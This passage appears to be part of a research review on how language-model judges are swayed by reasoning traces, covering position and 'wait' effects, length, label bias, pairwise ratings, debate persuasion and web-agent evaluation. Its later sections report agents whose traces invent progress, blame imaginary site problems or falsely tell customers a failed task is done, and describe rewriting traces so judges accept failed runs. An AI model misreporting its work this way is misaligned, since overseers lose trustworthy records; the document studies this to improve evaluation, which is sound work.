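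Sentences at the start did more damage than sentences at the end with every judge, although for DeepSeek-V3.1 the true sentences were about equally damaging in both places. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who notices an early error and then distrusts everything after it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the true sentences contain no error. An irrelevant opening may affect how the judge reads everything that follows, while an irrelevant ending comes after the judge has read the reasoning. Qwen3-32B even accepted a few more answers than before when the true sentences came last (88.8%, up from 85.0%).

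### "Let me think about it"

Wang and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on signs of deliberation, after noticing that DeepSeek judges favored whichever answer came second. On one preference set, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer 93% of the time when it came second and only 39% when it came first. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, the figures were 85% and 60%. GPT-4o favored the first answer, with figures of 70% and 84%.

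Wang and colleagues guessed that these judges treat the first answer as a step in the reasoning and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek judges shifted toward the second answer, an effect Wang and colleagues called "superficial reflection bias".

The phrase always sits between the two answers and is part of neither, so the experiment adds a sign of deliberation and changes the meaning of the order at the same time. In a model's own writing, "wait" usually introduces a correction. A judge might therefore treat the second answer as more carefully thought out, or read the phrase as a retraction of the first. The phrase might also strengthen an existing preference for the later answer just by marking the break between the two. DeepSeek-V3 had the larger preference for second place even though it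 isn't a reasoning model, which makes it harder to attribute the preference to training on reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data.

To isolate the cue, an experimenter would put the phrase inside one answer's trace, swap the order of the answers, and compare the phrase with a neutral one of the same length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which includes superficial reflection in a catalog of judging biases, keeps the original design, so it doesn't isolate the cue either. In its example, the first answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, followed by a line of "wait, wait, wait" and then the opposite answer.

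Wang and colleagues also tried three remedies for judging biases: a prompt warning against them, five worked examples of unbiased judging, and an instruction to reflect on possible bias. These helped considerably when the prompt falsely claimed that most people favored the wrong answer. On the preference set used for this test, average accuracy rose from 47% to 66% with the warning and to 74% with the examples. The remedies helped less with position bias. When the better answer came first, accuracy was 70% without a remedy and between 65% and 69% with one. When it came second, accuracy was 74% without a remedy and between 69% and 78% with one. Wang and colleagues didn't test the remedies on the "wait" phrase.

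Some evidence points against deliberation as a cause. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that judges mark answers down for expressing uncertainty, while human readers don't. In a trace full of "maybe" and "but wait", the penalty for sounding unsure might cancel out the benefit of sounding careful.

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) looked at how a judge treats the checking itself. They had GPT-5-mini mark 594,690 steps from solutions to math problems as sound or unsound. It approved 83.1% of the steps, while human markers approved 91.3%. The gap was larger, at 14.5 points, for steps in which the solving model checked its work. The judge rated single steps, so these results don't show how it would mark a final answer, but they give no sign that visible checking earns extra credit.

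A model can also check its work without using the words that usually signal checking. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), researchers suppressed humanlike markers of reflection in models' writing, and the models often went on checking and reconsidering their answers in plainer language. A judge that looked for phrases like "wait" would miss that checking, and it would wrongly credit the Green Day trace, where "Let me make sure" led to no check.

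### Which steps changed the answer

A judge could avoid being taken in by empty phrases if it could tell which steps in a trace mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on solutions to math problems. They cut each solution off before and after every step and had the model finish it 50 times from each point. The importance of a step is then the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching the answer it originally gave:

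importance of a step = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it moved this probability by more than ten percentage points in either direction. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, fewer than one step in 50 qualified.

Two steps from one geometry solution show how hard influential steps are to spot. In the first, the model wonders whether it made an error in the problem setup and decides to check again. This doesn't change its chance of reaching its final answer, which is correct. Later it wonders whether the error is in the coordinates of point A, and that step raises the chance from about 52% to 94%, because the model has found a wrong sign. Du and colleagues call the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. That's a little strong, since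 only the second names a specific point, and a careful reader might well guess that it mattered more.

They then asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step from the text. They scored each judge on how well its ratings ranked consequential steps above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.02. Even an ideal judge would score well below 1, because the true importance is an estimate from 50 samples. The best judge reached about a ninth of an ideal judge's score, and about a sixth on a set of problems from another competition.

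Training helped, but unevenly. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, about half of the ceiling. On solutions that ended in a correct answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of at least 0.51. Part of the difference may be that wrong solutions offered an easy clue, since the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. This pattern suggests that the model that wrote the solution sometimes made up its answer at the very end.

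Judges may still be able to check reasoning. A step can be valid and logically necessary and still score zero if the model would have worked it out anyway. Du and colleagues' example is working out part of a logical expression, which a strong model would do correctly from any starting point. A judge can verify such a step without knowing whether it changed the outcome. But the results suggest that a judge can't rely on a trace's apparent turning points, at least when the judge is a mid-sized open model and the reasoning is a small model's math.

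Signs of deliberation do have some value as evidence, however. In correct solutions by the model with thinking off, the kinds of steps that most often made a difference were those in which it checked itself or dealt with its own uncertainty. A judge that gives such steps some credit is therefore following a real pattern, although most of them change nothing.

Sometimes no step in the trace matters. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B, this time with thinking on, who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its responses. When the prompt also included a hint about the answer, this fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began. A judge that took such a trace to be the basis for the answer would be mistaken.

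### Length with the content held fixed

Longer traces tend to differ from shorter ones in many other ways, so a fair test of length has to add words without adding content. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CoLD* for single steps of math solutions. They lengthened each step by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite it more wordily, without changing its meaning or correctness, and scored both versions. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

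The scorers were process reward models, which developers train specifically to rate steps of reasoning. Such a model reads the solution so far and compares how strongly it favors two possible next symbols, "+" for correct and "−" for incorrect:

score = exp(l₊) ÷ (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

where l₊ and l₋ are the raw values it assigns to the two symbols. An ordinary language model that receives a whole trace and a request for a verdict may behave differently. Wordy rewriting also changes the style as well as the length, so duplication is the purer test of the two.

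Zheng and colleagues then corrected the bias, and their results suggest that length was only part of the problem. They used a scorer to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500. The uncorrected scorer's picks were right 44.8% of the time and averaged 556 tokens. Subtracting a simple penalty for length reduced the average to 495 tokens but didn't improve accuracy. A fuller correction, which also trained a second model to estimate how much of each score came from wordiness, raised accuracy to 49.2% and cut the average to 313 tokens. Zheng and colleagues think the scorer was also responding to redundant phrasing and drawn-out transitions.

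No one seems to have run the equivalent experiment on whole traces, with the content fixed, the length varied and an ordinary language model as the judge. The indirect evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that length is not a cause. The sentences Tu and colleagues added made the traces longer but usually lowered the pass rate. In Cai and colleagues' study, generic filler reversed far fewer verdicts than a plausible explanation did. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini became stricter toward the end of a solution, whereas a judge that favored length should become more lenient. This is only a correlation, because later steps may differ from earlier ones in other ways.

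An answer's length affects a judge's verdict, but the effect seems smaller when the judge reasons first. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges with thinking turned on scored 83.5 for consistency on the wordiness test, compared with 73.9 for judges without it.

### Whether judges mention what swayed them

Two studies suggest that asking the judge to explain its verdict is not a good way to find the cause. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of labeled answers. The labels gave either the year an answer was written (2025 or 1950) or its author (an expert, an ordinary person, a language model or unknown). The researchers then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged.

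On 100 pairs of explanations written by Reddit users, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. Calling one author an expert and the other unknown produced a difference of 18 points. The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice, and not one of those reasons mentioned a label. They talked about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. (With only 100 pairs per test, the smaller differences, such as 4 points between human and machine authors, could be chance.)

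*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The title is too strong, because some judges did mention some labels. Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in 57% of its reasons on the Reddit questions, and Gemma 3 27B did so in 46%. Both still favored the newer label by more than 30 points, so mentioning the date didn't stop it from influencing them. On pairs of short stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points depending on the dates, which it never mentioned.

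Judges can also cite a factor that barely affects their choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the Reddit questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Someone who read only the reasons would suspect a racial bias that the verdicts barely show and, with most of the judges, would miss a large preference for recent dates.

Both studies may exaggerate how little judges reveal about what swayed them, because the reply format asked for the choice before the reason. A judge that reasons before choosing may reveal more. When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 that most people preferred the wrong answer, its accuracy on one preference dataset fell from 73% to 37%, and its reasoning openly discussed the majority view. It started with its own assessment, noted the conflict, and gradually rebuilt its case around the popular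 choice.

None of these labels is a reasoning trace, and Tu and colleagues told their judges to give a verdict "without any other words", so we still don't know whether judges would mention a trace that had swayed them. Even a mention would be hard to interpret, because a judge could write "The reasoning is clear and well supported" after checking every step or after noticing only the smooth prose. An auditor learns more by changing one thing and getting a new verdict, as both label studies did. For a trace, that means getting verdicts on the same answers with and without it, then altering one feature of the trace at a time.

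## Can visible reasoning decide a head-to-head comparison?

Visible reasoning can probably decide a close comparison if the judge sees it for only one of the two answers, but the evidence is indirect because the judge marked one answer at a time in most experiments so far. Marking a single answer requires a threshold for how confident the judge must be to accept it, and visible reasoning often lowers that threshold. Picking a winner is a different task because the judge needs no threshold and only has to find one answer more convincing than the other.

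When a judge sees reasoning traces from both models, their effects can cancel out. But if someone pastes the raw outputs of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model into the judge's prompt, only one output includes a trace, and nothing offsets its effect. A rule of showing the judge everything therefore changes the conditions for only one side of that comparison.

### From acceptance rates to win rates

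In Tu and colleagues' Natural Questions results, the Qwen3-8B judge accepted about 84% of correct answers without a trace and about 86% of wrong answers with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were about 91% and 8%. These rates roughly suggest that, in a head-to-head comparison, a trace could make a wrong answer competitive with a correct answer that lacks one if Qwen3-8B is the judge, but not if Claude Sonnet 4.5 is.

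To turn these figures into win rates, we need a rule for ties. Suppose the judge marks each answer separately, picks the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. Then

win rate of the wrong answer = ½ + ½ × (acceptance rate of the wrong answer − acceptance rate of the correct answer)

For each of the four ways of showing a pair, the table gives the share of contests that the wrong answer would win under this rule.

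| What the judge sees | Qwen3-8B as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No traces | 33% | 19% |
| Trace for the wrong answer only | 51% | 9% |
| Trace for the correct answer only | 27% | 36% |
| Both traces | 45% | 26% |

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, showing a trace for only the wrong answer raises that answer's win rate from a third to a half. Showing both traces doesn't fully undo this increase, because traces helped wrong answers more than correct ones. With Claude as the judge, a trace makes its answer less likely to win, so the wrong answer wins most often when only the correct one has a trace.

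These win rates are inferred from pointwise data, not measured. A judge that reads two answers together might behave differently. A correct answer without a trace could make it doubt the wrong answer's trace, or the trace could give it a reason to reject the correct answer. The coin toss also makes the judge less discerning than it would be in practice, since a judge can prefer one of two answers that it would accept separately. If we assume instead that the judge picks whichever answer it finds more convincing, using the same bell curves as for d′, the wrong answer wins 24% of contests when neither answer has a trace and 51% when only the wrong one does. That jump is larger than with the coin toss, but the contest still ends up about even.

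### What a trace could be worth in rating points

Leaderboards built from pairwise verdicts often report ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The scale converts a win rate into a gap between two ratings:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate))

A win rate of 50% means no gap, and 60% means a gap of about 70 points. The same change in win rate shifts the gap more when the rate is near 0% or 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% adds about 130 points.

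Two models that give the same answers should have equal ratings, even if only one shows its reasoning traces. Under the coin-toss rule, the win rate of the model with traces depends only on how much the traces change the judge's pass rate. If both models gave Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions and Qwen3-8B were the judge, the model with traces would win 65% of the time, which would put its rating about 110 points above the other's. With Claude as the judge, its rating would be about 85 points below the other's, and with GPT-4o, about 10 points below.

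If both models instead gave DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, the one that shows its traces would gain about 140 points with GPT-4o as the judge. With Claude as the judge, it would gain about 70, whereas showing Qwen3-8B's traces lost points. The effect of a trace therefore depends on which model wrote it and which model is judging, and it can be negative.

This kind of error would be hard to spot in a leaderboard's own data. Suppose showing a reasoning trace raised every model's rating by 70 points relative to models that don't show one. Within each group, the models would still be ranked in the right order. The ratings would also predict new verdicts well, because the same judge would keep making the same mistake.

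### Two worked solutions side by side

The best pairwise evidence about visible reasoning comes from math. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight open models solve problems from three datasets, then had the same models judge pairs of solutions. The judges reasoned before choosing, had to pick one solution, and saw each pair in both orders. Both solutions always included their working, so the experiment shows how judges weigh two visible lines of reasoning but can't measure what happens when only one side shows its working.

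When exactly one solution was correct, the best judge, Qwen 2 72B, picked it 86% of the time on grade-school problems and 80% of the time on hard competition problems. The four smallest judges picked it between 51% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The judges strongly favored the more capable model, which these averages don't show. Qwen 2 72B solved 51% of the competition problems, and Mistral 7B v0.1 solved 3%. When Qwen judged its own solutions against Mistral's, it picked the correct one 99.1% of the time if only Qwen was right, but just 6.1% of the time if only Mistral was right. Llama 3 70B and Yi 1.5 34B judged the same pair of models and picked Mistral's correct solutions only 6.2% and 6.5% of the time, so Qwen's result probably wasn't just a preference for its own work.

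That pairing is one of the most extreme in the study, and it rests on only about 20 problems. On grade-school problems, Yi 1.5 34B picked Mistral's correct solution over its own wrong one much more often, 52.5% of the time. Across the study, though, the larger the gap in ability between the two competing models, the more often the judge picked the stronger one's solution. This gap accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in how often judges picked the correct solution.

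Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and that this misleads the judges. The judges may also have erred because Mistral's correct answers came from poor reasoning. A model that solves 3% of problems may get some of them right by luck, and a judge that prefers the better reasoning will then pick the wrong answer. The study scored only final answers, so it can't rule this out.

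The judge's preference for stronger models reduces its overall accuracy little, because a weak model is rarely right when a strong one is wrong. Qwen was right and Mistral wrong on 50.2% of the competition problems, while Mistral was right and Qwen wrong on 1.4%. A judge that recognized Qwen's writing and always chose it would pick the correct solution on 97.3% of the problems that only one model got right. The actual judge did so on 96.6%, so it was no more accurate by reading the solutions closely than it would have been by knowing which model wrote each one.

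This also explains why the judges ranked models well even though they were unreliable on single problems. Qwen 2 72B put the better model ahead in every pairing but one, which was between two versions of Mistral 7B that both failed almost all the competition problems. Convincing writing is a useful sign of ability as long as better models also write more convincingly. Showing only one model's reasoning could break that link, since a developer can make a trace visible by changing a setting, without improving the answers.

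### When the numbers change and the steps stay

Stephan and colleagues also altered the solutions to see what the judges relied on. First, they swapped the two final answers and left the reasoning in place. The four larger judges still chose the same model's solution in 71% to 79% of cases and switched in 12% to 21%. In the rest, they didn't give a usable verdict.

In one of the altered problems, a woman has 80 sticky notes, buys a package, uses 220 and has 23 left, so the package must have held 163. One solution correctly adds 220 and 23 to get 243 and subtracts the original 80, but after the swap it gives the result as 197. The other solution has muddled working but now ends with 163. The judge picked the first solution and praised it for calculating accurately.

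Stephan and colleagues take results like this as evidence that judges rely heavily on writing style. The example fits better with a judge that followed a sound method and failed to check one subtraction. That is a bad mistake when the job is to find the correct answer, but it isn't a preference for style, because the method really was better.

Their other alteration tests style more cleanly. They replaced every number in both solutions with an X and told the judges to look only at the reasoning. Three of the judges kept their original choice in 56% to 63% of cases, and Yi 1.5 34B did so in 45%. Excluding unusable verdicts, the three kept it in 67% to 68% of cases and Yi in 55%, where chance would give 50%. So the judges could recover some of their earlier preferences from the words alone, though the words still describe the method as well as reflect the style.

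A simple program given only the vocabulary of the two solutions, with all digits removed, predicted the judges' choices about 60% of the time. A small language model given the judge's full prompt reached 64% to 68%. Wording has some influence on which solution wins, but the verdict seems to depend mostly on something else.

### Removing both traces

An experimenter has to remove a reasoning trace to measure its effect on pairwise verdicts. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this as a check in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a study of whether a chatbot needs access to its own earlier replies. Each model answered the same message twice, once with the full conversation and once with its earlier replies blanked out. GPT-5 then picked the better answer, or declared a tie, on quality and on staying on topic. The messages came from 350 real conversations.

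In the main experiment, GPT-5 read both traces along with both answers. Huang and colleagues repeated one comparison without the traces and found broadly the same results. Qwen3-4B's answer written with the full conversation still won on quality. For two other models, a rough tie became a slight lead. GPT-OSS-20B now did slightly better without its earlier replies, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with them. The repeat couldn't show whether traces mattered for the fourth model, GPT-5.2, because it doesn't expose them and the judge had never seen any.

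Huang and colleagues conclude that access to the traces doesn't substantially change their findings. That seems right for their question, although they compare the repeat with two different versions of the main experiment, so the small shifts are hard to interpret. It reveals very little about one-sided showing, as a simple model of the contest makes clear:

observed rating gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + (pull of A's trace − pull of B's trace)

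Here the pull of a trace is the number of rating points it adds when the judge can see it, and zero when the judge can't. Huang and colleagues compared each model with itself, so both traces came from the same model, probably had a similar length and style, and would have had nearly equal pulls. If each trace added about 100 points, the second bracket would be close to zero with both traces shown and exactly zero with both hidden. The two experiments would then agree, even though a comparison that showed only one trace would be wrong by about 100 points.

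GPT-5's comments suggest that it didn't always respond favorably to a trace. It described one Qwen3-4B response as "a long, repetitive internal monologue" and said that others never reached a conclusion. The judge's prompt presented the trace and the answer as a single response and included an instruction to look out for repetition and filler. Qwen3-4B also had a limit of 1,024 tokens with its thinking mode on, so some of its responses may have been cut off before the reasoning was complete. In a comparison where only one model's trace was visible, that model could easily have lost points under these conditions. However, a judge's stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced its verdict, and Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

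### One model reads another's reasoning

Debate experiments, in which a model that already has an answer reads another model's message and decides whether to switch, come closer to one-sided showing. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another, some of them with thinking both on and off. The factual questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They kept only the questions that the reader had answered correctly, and the persuader argued for a particular wrong option. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the reader switched to that option.

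Showing the persuader's thinking alongside its message raised the persuasion rate by 21 percentage points on average. When thinking was turned on but not shown, the rate fell by 8.7 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the persuader and by 2.4 with Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 with Tencent's Hunyuan-7B.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thinking with three kinds of filler text, each as long as the original, and kept the persuader's message in place.

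| What came with the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced most of the gain that real thinking did, and repeating the conclusion produced more. This is the strongest evidence so far that a longer trace can sway a reader even when the added text is worthless. It is hard to reconcile with the results for pointwise judges, where four irrelevant sentences usually lowered the pass rate and generic filler reversed few verdicts. Readers may ignore a block of obvious padding but treat four stray facts about bones and oceans as part of a confused argument. Another possible reason is that the pointwise judges had to be sure before accepting an answer, so anything odd counted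 against it. Neither reason explains why padding would help an answer in a head-to-head comparison.

Content mattered too, since using another model's thinking lowered the persuasion rate to well below the rate with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The other model's thinking may also have supported the correct option, giving the reader a good reason not to switch.

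An experiment that counts only switches from right to wrong can't show whether visible thinking also helps readers who start out wrong. The persuaders were also assigned an option to argue for, whereas a competitor on a leaderboard normally tries to answer correctly.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the pull of reasoning in a more ordinary debate, where three copies of a small open model answered a question, read one another's responses and answered again. The researchers cut the other copies' responses down to the bare answer or to the reasoning without its final line. They then measured how far each version moved the reader from its own answer, X, toward the other copy's answer, Y:

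margin = log(probability of Y) − log(probability of X)

For Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer moved this margin by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31, so the reasoning accounted for about 69% of the sum of the two effects. The share was 60% for Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. These shares are approximate, because reasoning usually makes its answer clear even without the last line. Comparing the bare answer with the full response avoids that problem. In Qwen3.5-9B, the full response moved the margin by about 1.95, compared with 0.59 for the bare answer, so adding the reasoning multiplied the odds of Y against X by almost four.

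Batra and colleagues' experiment is close to a one-sided test, though they don't describe it that way. The reader could always see its own previous response. When the researchers cut the other copies' responses down to bare answers, only the reader's response still included reasoning, and the other copies lost much of their influence. However, the reasoning was part of an ordinary written response, and a raw trace with false starts might have had a weaker effect.

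Unlike a judge, a debater also has an answer to defend. When Batra and colleagues relabeled another copy's response as the reader's own, without changing its wording, the margin moved toward that response by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by less than 0.04. An outside judge has no earlier answer labeled as its own, so a visible trace might sway the judge more easily than it sways a debater.

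Reasoning before answering seems to prevent some bad switches, but much of what a swayed reader writes comes after it has already switched. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, readers with thinking turned on were harder to mislead, by 10.4 points when they could see the persuader's thinking and 3.4 points when they couldn't. Batra and colleagues made their readers answer immediately after reading the other responses. Among the Qwen3.5-9B readers that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one at that point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer after thinking again alone.

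### Votes from people and the missing experiment

Some leaderboards rely on human judges. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. Because voters might favor an answer for its length or formatting, its operators introduced a correction called style control in 2024. They added terms to the rating formula for differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. They use these terms to estimate how much each feature helps an answer win, and remove that advantage from the rating.

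Style control corrects only for the features in its formula. If voters can see a trace but the formula counts only the words of the final answer, any advantage from the trace stays in the rating. Counting the trace's words as well might not fix this, because a thousand extra words of trace may affect a voter differently from a thousand extra words of answer. If voters never see the trace, no correction is needed, although the reasoning may still have improved the answer.

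A rating formula can account for visible traces with a separate term, but only if the same model appears both with and without its trace. If some models always show a trace and the others never do, even more votes can't separate the effect of the traces from real differences in ability, because adding the same number of points to every model that shows its traces would explain the votes equally well.

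None of these studies of pairwise judging and debate ran the experiment that would settle the matter. In it, a judge would compare the same pairs of answers under four conditions, with both traces shown, neither shown, only the first shown, and only the second shown. Under the simple model of the contest, the average effect of a trace is half the difference between the rating gaps in the two one-sided conditions. Each pair should contain one correct and one wrong answer, to show which gains more from its trace. About 200 pairs are enough to detect a shift in the win rate from 50% to 60% four times out of five.

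## Does a judge believe an agent's reasoning over the record of its actions?

Judges sometimes believe an agent's reasoning even when the record of its actions contradicts it, and weaker judges often do. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by clicking through a travel site to find a hotel. It writes reasoning before each action, and this reasoning makes up its trace. The judge decides whether the agent succeeded, and it often sees the trace along with the actions and screenshots of the web pages.

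Web agents are a good test of how far judges trust a reasoning trace, because the judge can compare what the agent wrote with the screenshots. When a trace is about a factual question, the judge often has only its own knowledge to check it against. Researchers can also rewrite a web agent's reasoning without changing its actions or screenshots. The rewrite doesn't affect whether the agent succeeded, so a good judge should give the same verdict.

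*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 runs. In one of them, the task was to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025. The agent wrote that it needed to select March 30 but clicked March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed the wrong date and marked the run as a failure. In a rewritten version of the trace, the agent claimed it had selected March 30 and that the site had confirmed the date. The judge then marked the run as a success, although the list of actions still showed the click on March 31.

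### 800 runs with new reasoning

The researchers write a run of K steps as

T = (o₁, c₁, a₁), (o₂, c₂, a₂), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)

where o is what the agent saw, c is its reasoning and a is its action. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in five different ways, and every o and a stayed the same. Nine judges that can read images then gave their verdicts.

The runs cover 659 tasks, such as shopping, booking rooms and filling in forms. The researchers collected 500 with two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 405B. They took the other 300 from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), in which experts labeled each run as a success or a failure.

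For their own 500 runs, the researchers treated GPT-5's verdict as the truth. One person checked 50 tasks by hand and agreed with GPT-5 every time. This mainly shows that GPT-5 recognizes failures, because the scores of two other models on the same 50 tasks imply that only two or four were successes, compared with about 55% of the main set. GPT-5 also read the original traces, which may have misled it into labeling some failures as successes.

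The study has two main measures. One is the change in the false acceptance rate, which here is the share of failed runs that the judge calls successful:

change = false acceptance rate with rewritten reasoning − false acceptance rate with original reasoning

The effect can be measured as the increase in the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, or as the share of its correct failure verdicts that it reverses. The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs were failures. GPT-4o accepted 105 of these (29%) with the original reasoning and about 203 (56%) when the new reasoning contained invented progress, an increase of 27 percentage points. It reversed 41.8% of its 255 correct failure verdicts, or about 107. The net increase was only about 98 because a few verdicts changed from acceptance to failure.

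The increase of "up to 90%" in the abstract is relative, so it can make a strong judge look weak. When the trace blamed made-up problems with the website, o4-mini's false acceptance rate rose by 117%, but only from about 6% to 14%. It still accepted fewer failed runs than GPT-4o had with the original reasoning.

### Confident, careful and false

Two of the five rewrites changed only the style. One made the agent sound confident and competent, and the other slow and careful. The remaining three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming imaginary problems with the website, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

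Invented progress had the largest effect on average. It raised the false acceptance rate by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model. Style changes alone, such as a confident tone, typically raised it by 5 to 10 points. Blaming the website raised it by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for o4-mini.

Rewriting the trace in a careful style had little effect. This is better evidence about signs of deliberation than the earlier experiment that put "wait, wait, wait" between two answers, because here the signs are inside the trace and the events are the same. The careful rewrites also described each step at greater length, so the result is evidence against the idea that judges reward apparent effort or length by itself.

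Style and content are harder to separate for the confident tone. In one example, an agent types a search for black dress shoes, and the confident version adds that this step "establishes the correct search parameters". This addition changes the tone but also makes a claim about the search, so some of the 5 to 10 points may come from claims like this one.

Rewriting also removed admissions of trouble. In the original Beppu trace, the agent wrote that it needed to correct the check-out date, but in the rewritten trace it said that both dates were "perfectly set". The judge may have changed its verdict partly because the admission was gone. But this probably explains little of the overall increase. When the researchers removed the reasoning, judges recognized fewer successes, but the share of their acceptances that were right stayed about the same or rose slightly. They must therefore have accepted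 somewhat fewer failures, even though all the admissions were gone.

F1, a common score, didn't predict how easily false claims would mislead the judges. It combines the share of real successes that a judge finds with the share of its acceptances that are right. GLM-4.1V scored 85.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85.5, yet false claims of progress raised GLM's false acceptance rate by more than 20 points and Claude's by about 7.5. Their false acceptance rates with the original reasoning, 31% for GLM and 16% for Claude, were a better predictor.

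GPT-4o's difficulty reading screenshots explains part of the problem. Invented progress raised its false acceptance rate by 27.3 points when it saw the images and by 17.5 points when it read captions of them instead. But GPT-5-mini, one of the more robust judges, wrote the captions, so it had already done some of the work of reading the record for GPT-4o.

### Passing a run after noticing what went wrong

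A judge can also reach the wrong verdict even when it gets the facts right. One task was to find the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. The agent found a sale for $1.08 billion, realized the building was an office complex, and asked the user whether to keep looking. Claude Sonnet 4 first marked this a failure. After reading a more confident version of the trace, it again noted the building was an office complex, but it praised the agent's "good analytical skills" and marked the run a success.

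In another run, the agent had to summarize every entry of a certain type in an online catalog of plasmids, which are small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. It opened four of the eight to ten matching entries and stopped. Claude first marked the run as a failure because it was incomplete. When Claude saw a new trace in which the agent blamed the page's unstable layout, it credited the agent with overcoming technical challenges.

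In the Beppu case, the judge believed something false about what had happened. In the apartment and catalog cases, the trace instead led Claude to lower its standard for success, so comparing the trace with the screenshots more carefully might not have helped. A list of what the agent had to deliver seems a better remedy for that.

Both measures cover only failed runs, so we can't tell from them whether the changes make judges more lenient toward all agents or worse at telling success from failure (a lower d′). If only failing agents invented progress, GPT-4o's d′ would fall from about 1.9 to 1.2.

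### Agents that claim success without having earned it

A language model rewrote these traces after the fact, and real agents might not write that way. So the researchers also ran a case study with two live agents, both based on GPT-5-mini, on 50 web tasks. They told one agent to describe any problems plainly, and the other to use confident language and treat problems as minor. The agents succeeded almost equally often, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9.

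The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the case study, which is that an agent told to be confident may also act differently. Two agents with the same success rate can fail on different tasks, or one can get closer to finishing before it fails. Part of the gap would appear with almost any agent that often fails, because GPT-4o accepted 29% of failed runs even with unaltered reasoning. The 800 rewritten runs are stronger evidence because rewriting the reasoning left the agents' behavior unchanged.

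Some agents falsely claim success even without being told to sound confident. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. In almost half of the airline and retail runs that failed, the agent told the customer that the job was done. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, at 79% of its failures across all tasks. In those runs, it tended to argue in its trace that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

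Five judges were poor at separating these false successes from real ones. Advani scored each judge by how often it rated a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random real success. Random guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt. Removing the agent's closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64. When it saw only the user's requests and the tools' output, and nothing the agent wrote, it scored 0.61.

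Confident language doesn't seem to be the main problem, because removing it helped too little. On another set of tasks, the judges saw only the agents' calls to various apps. They still didn't check whether any of those calls had changed anything, and they seemed to treat a long series of them as a sign of success.

Among agents that failed, the judges rated those that claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that admitted failure. This is partly sensible, because an admission is good evidence of failure. But it also means an honest agent is more likely to get a failing mark than a dishonest one that did equally badly.

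### What helps a judge, and what it costs

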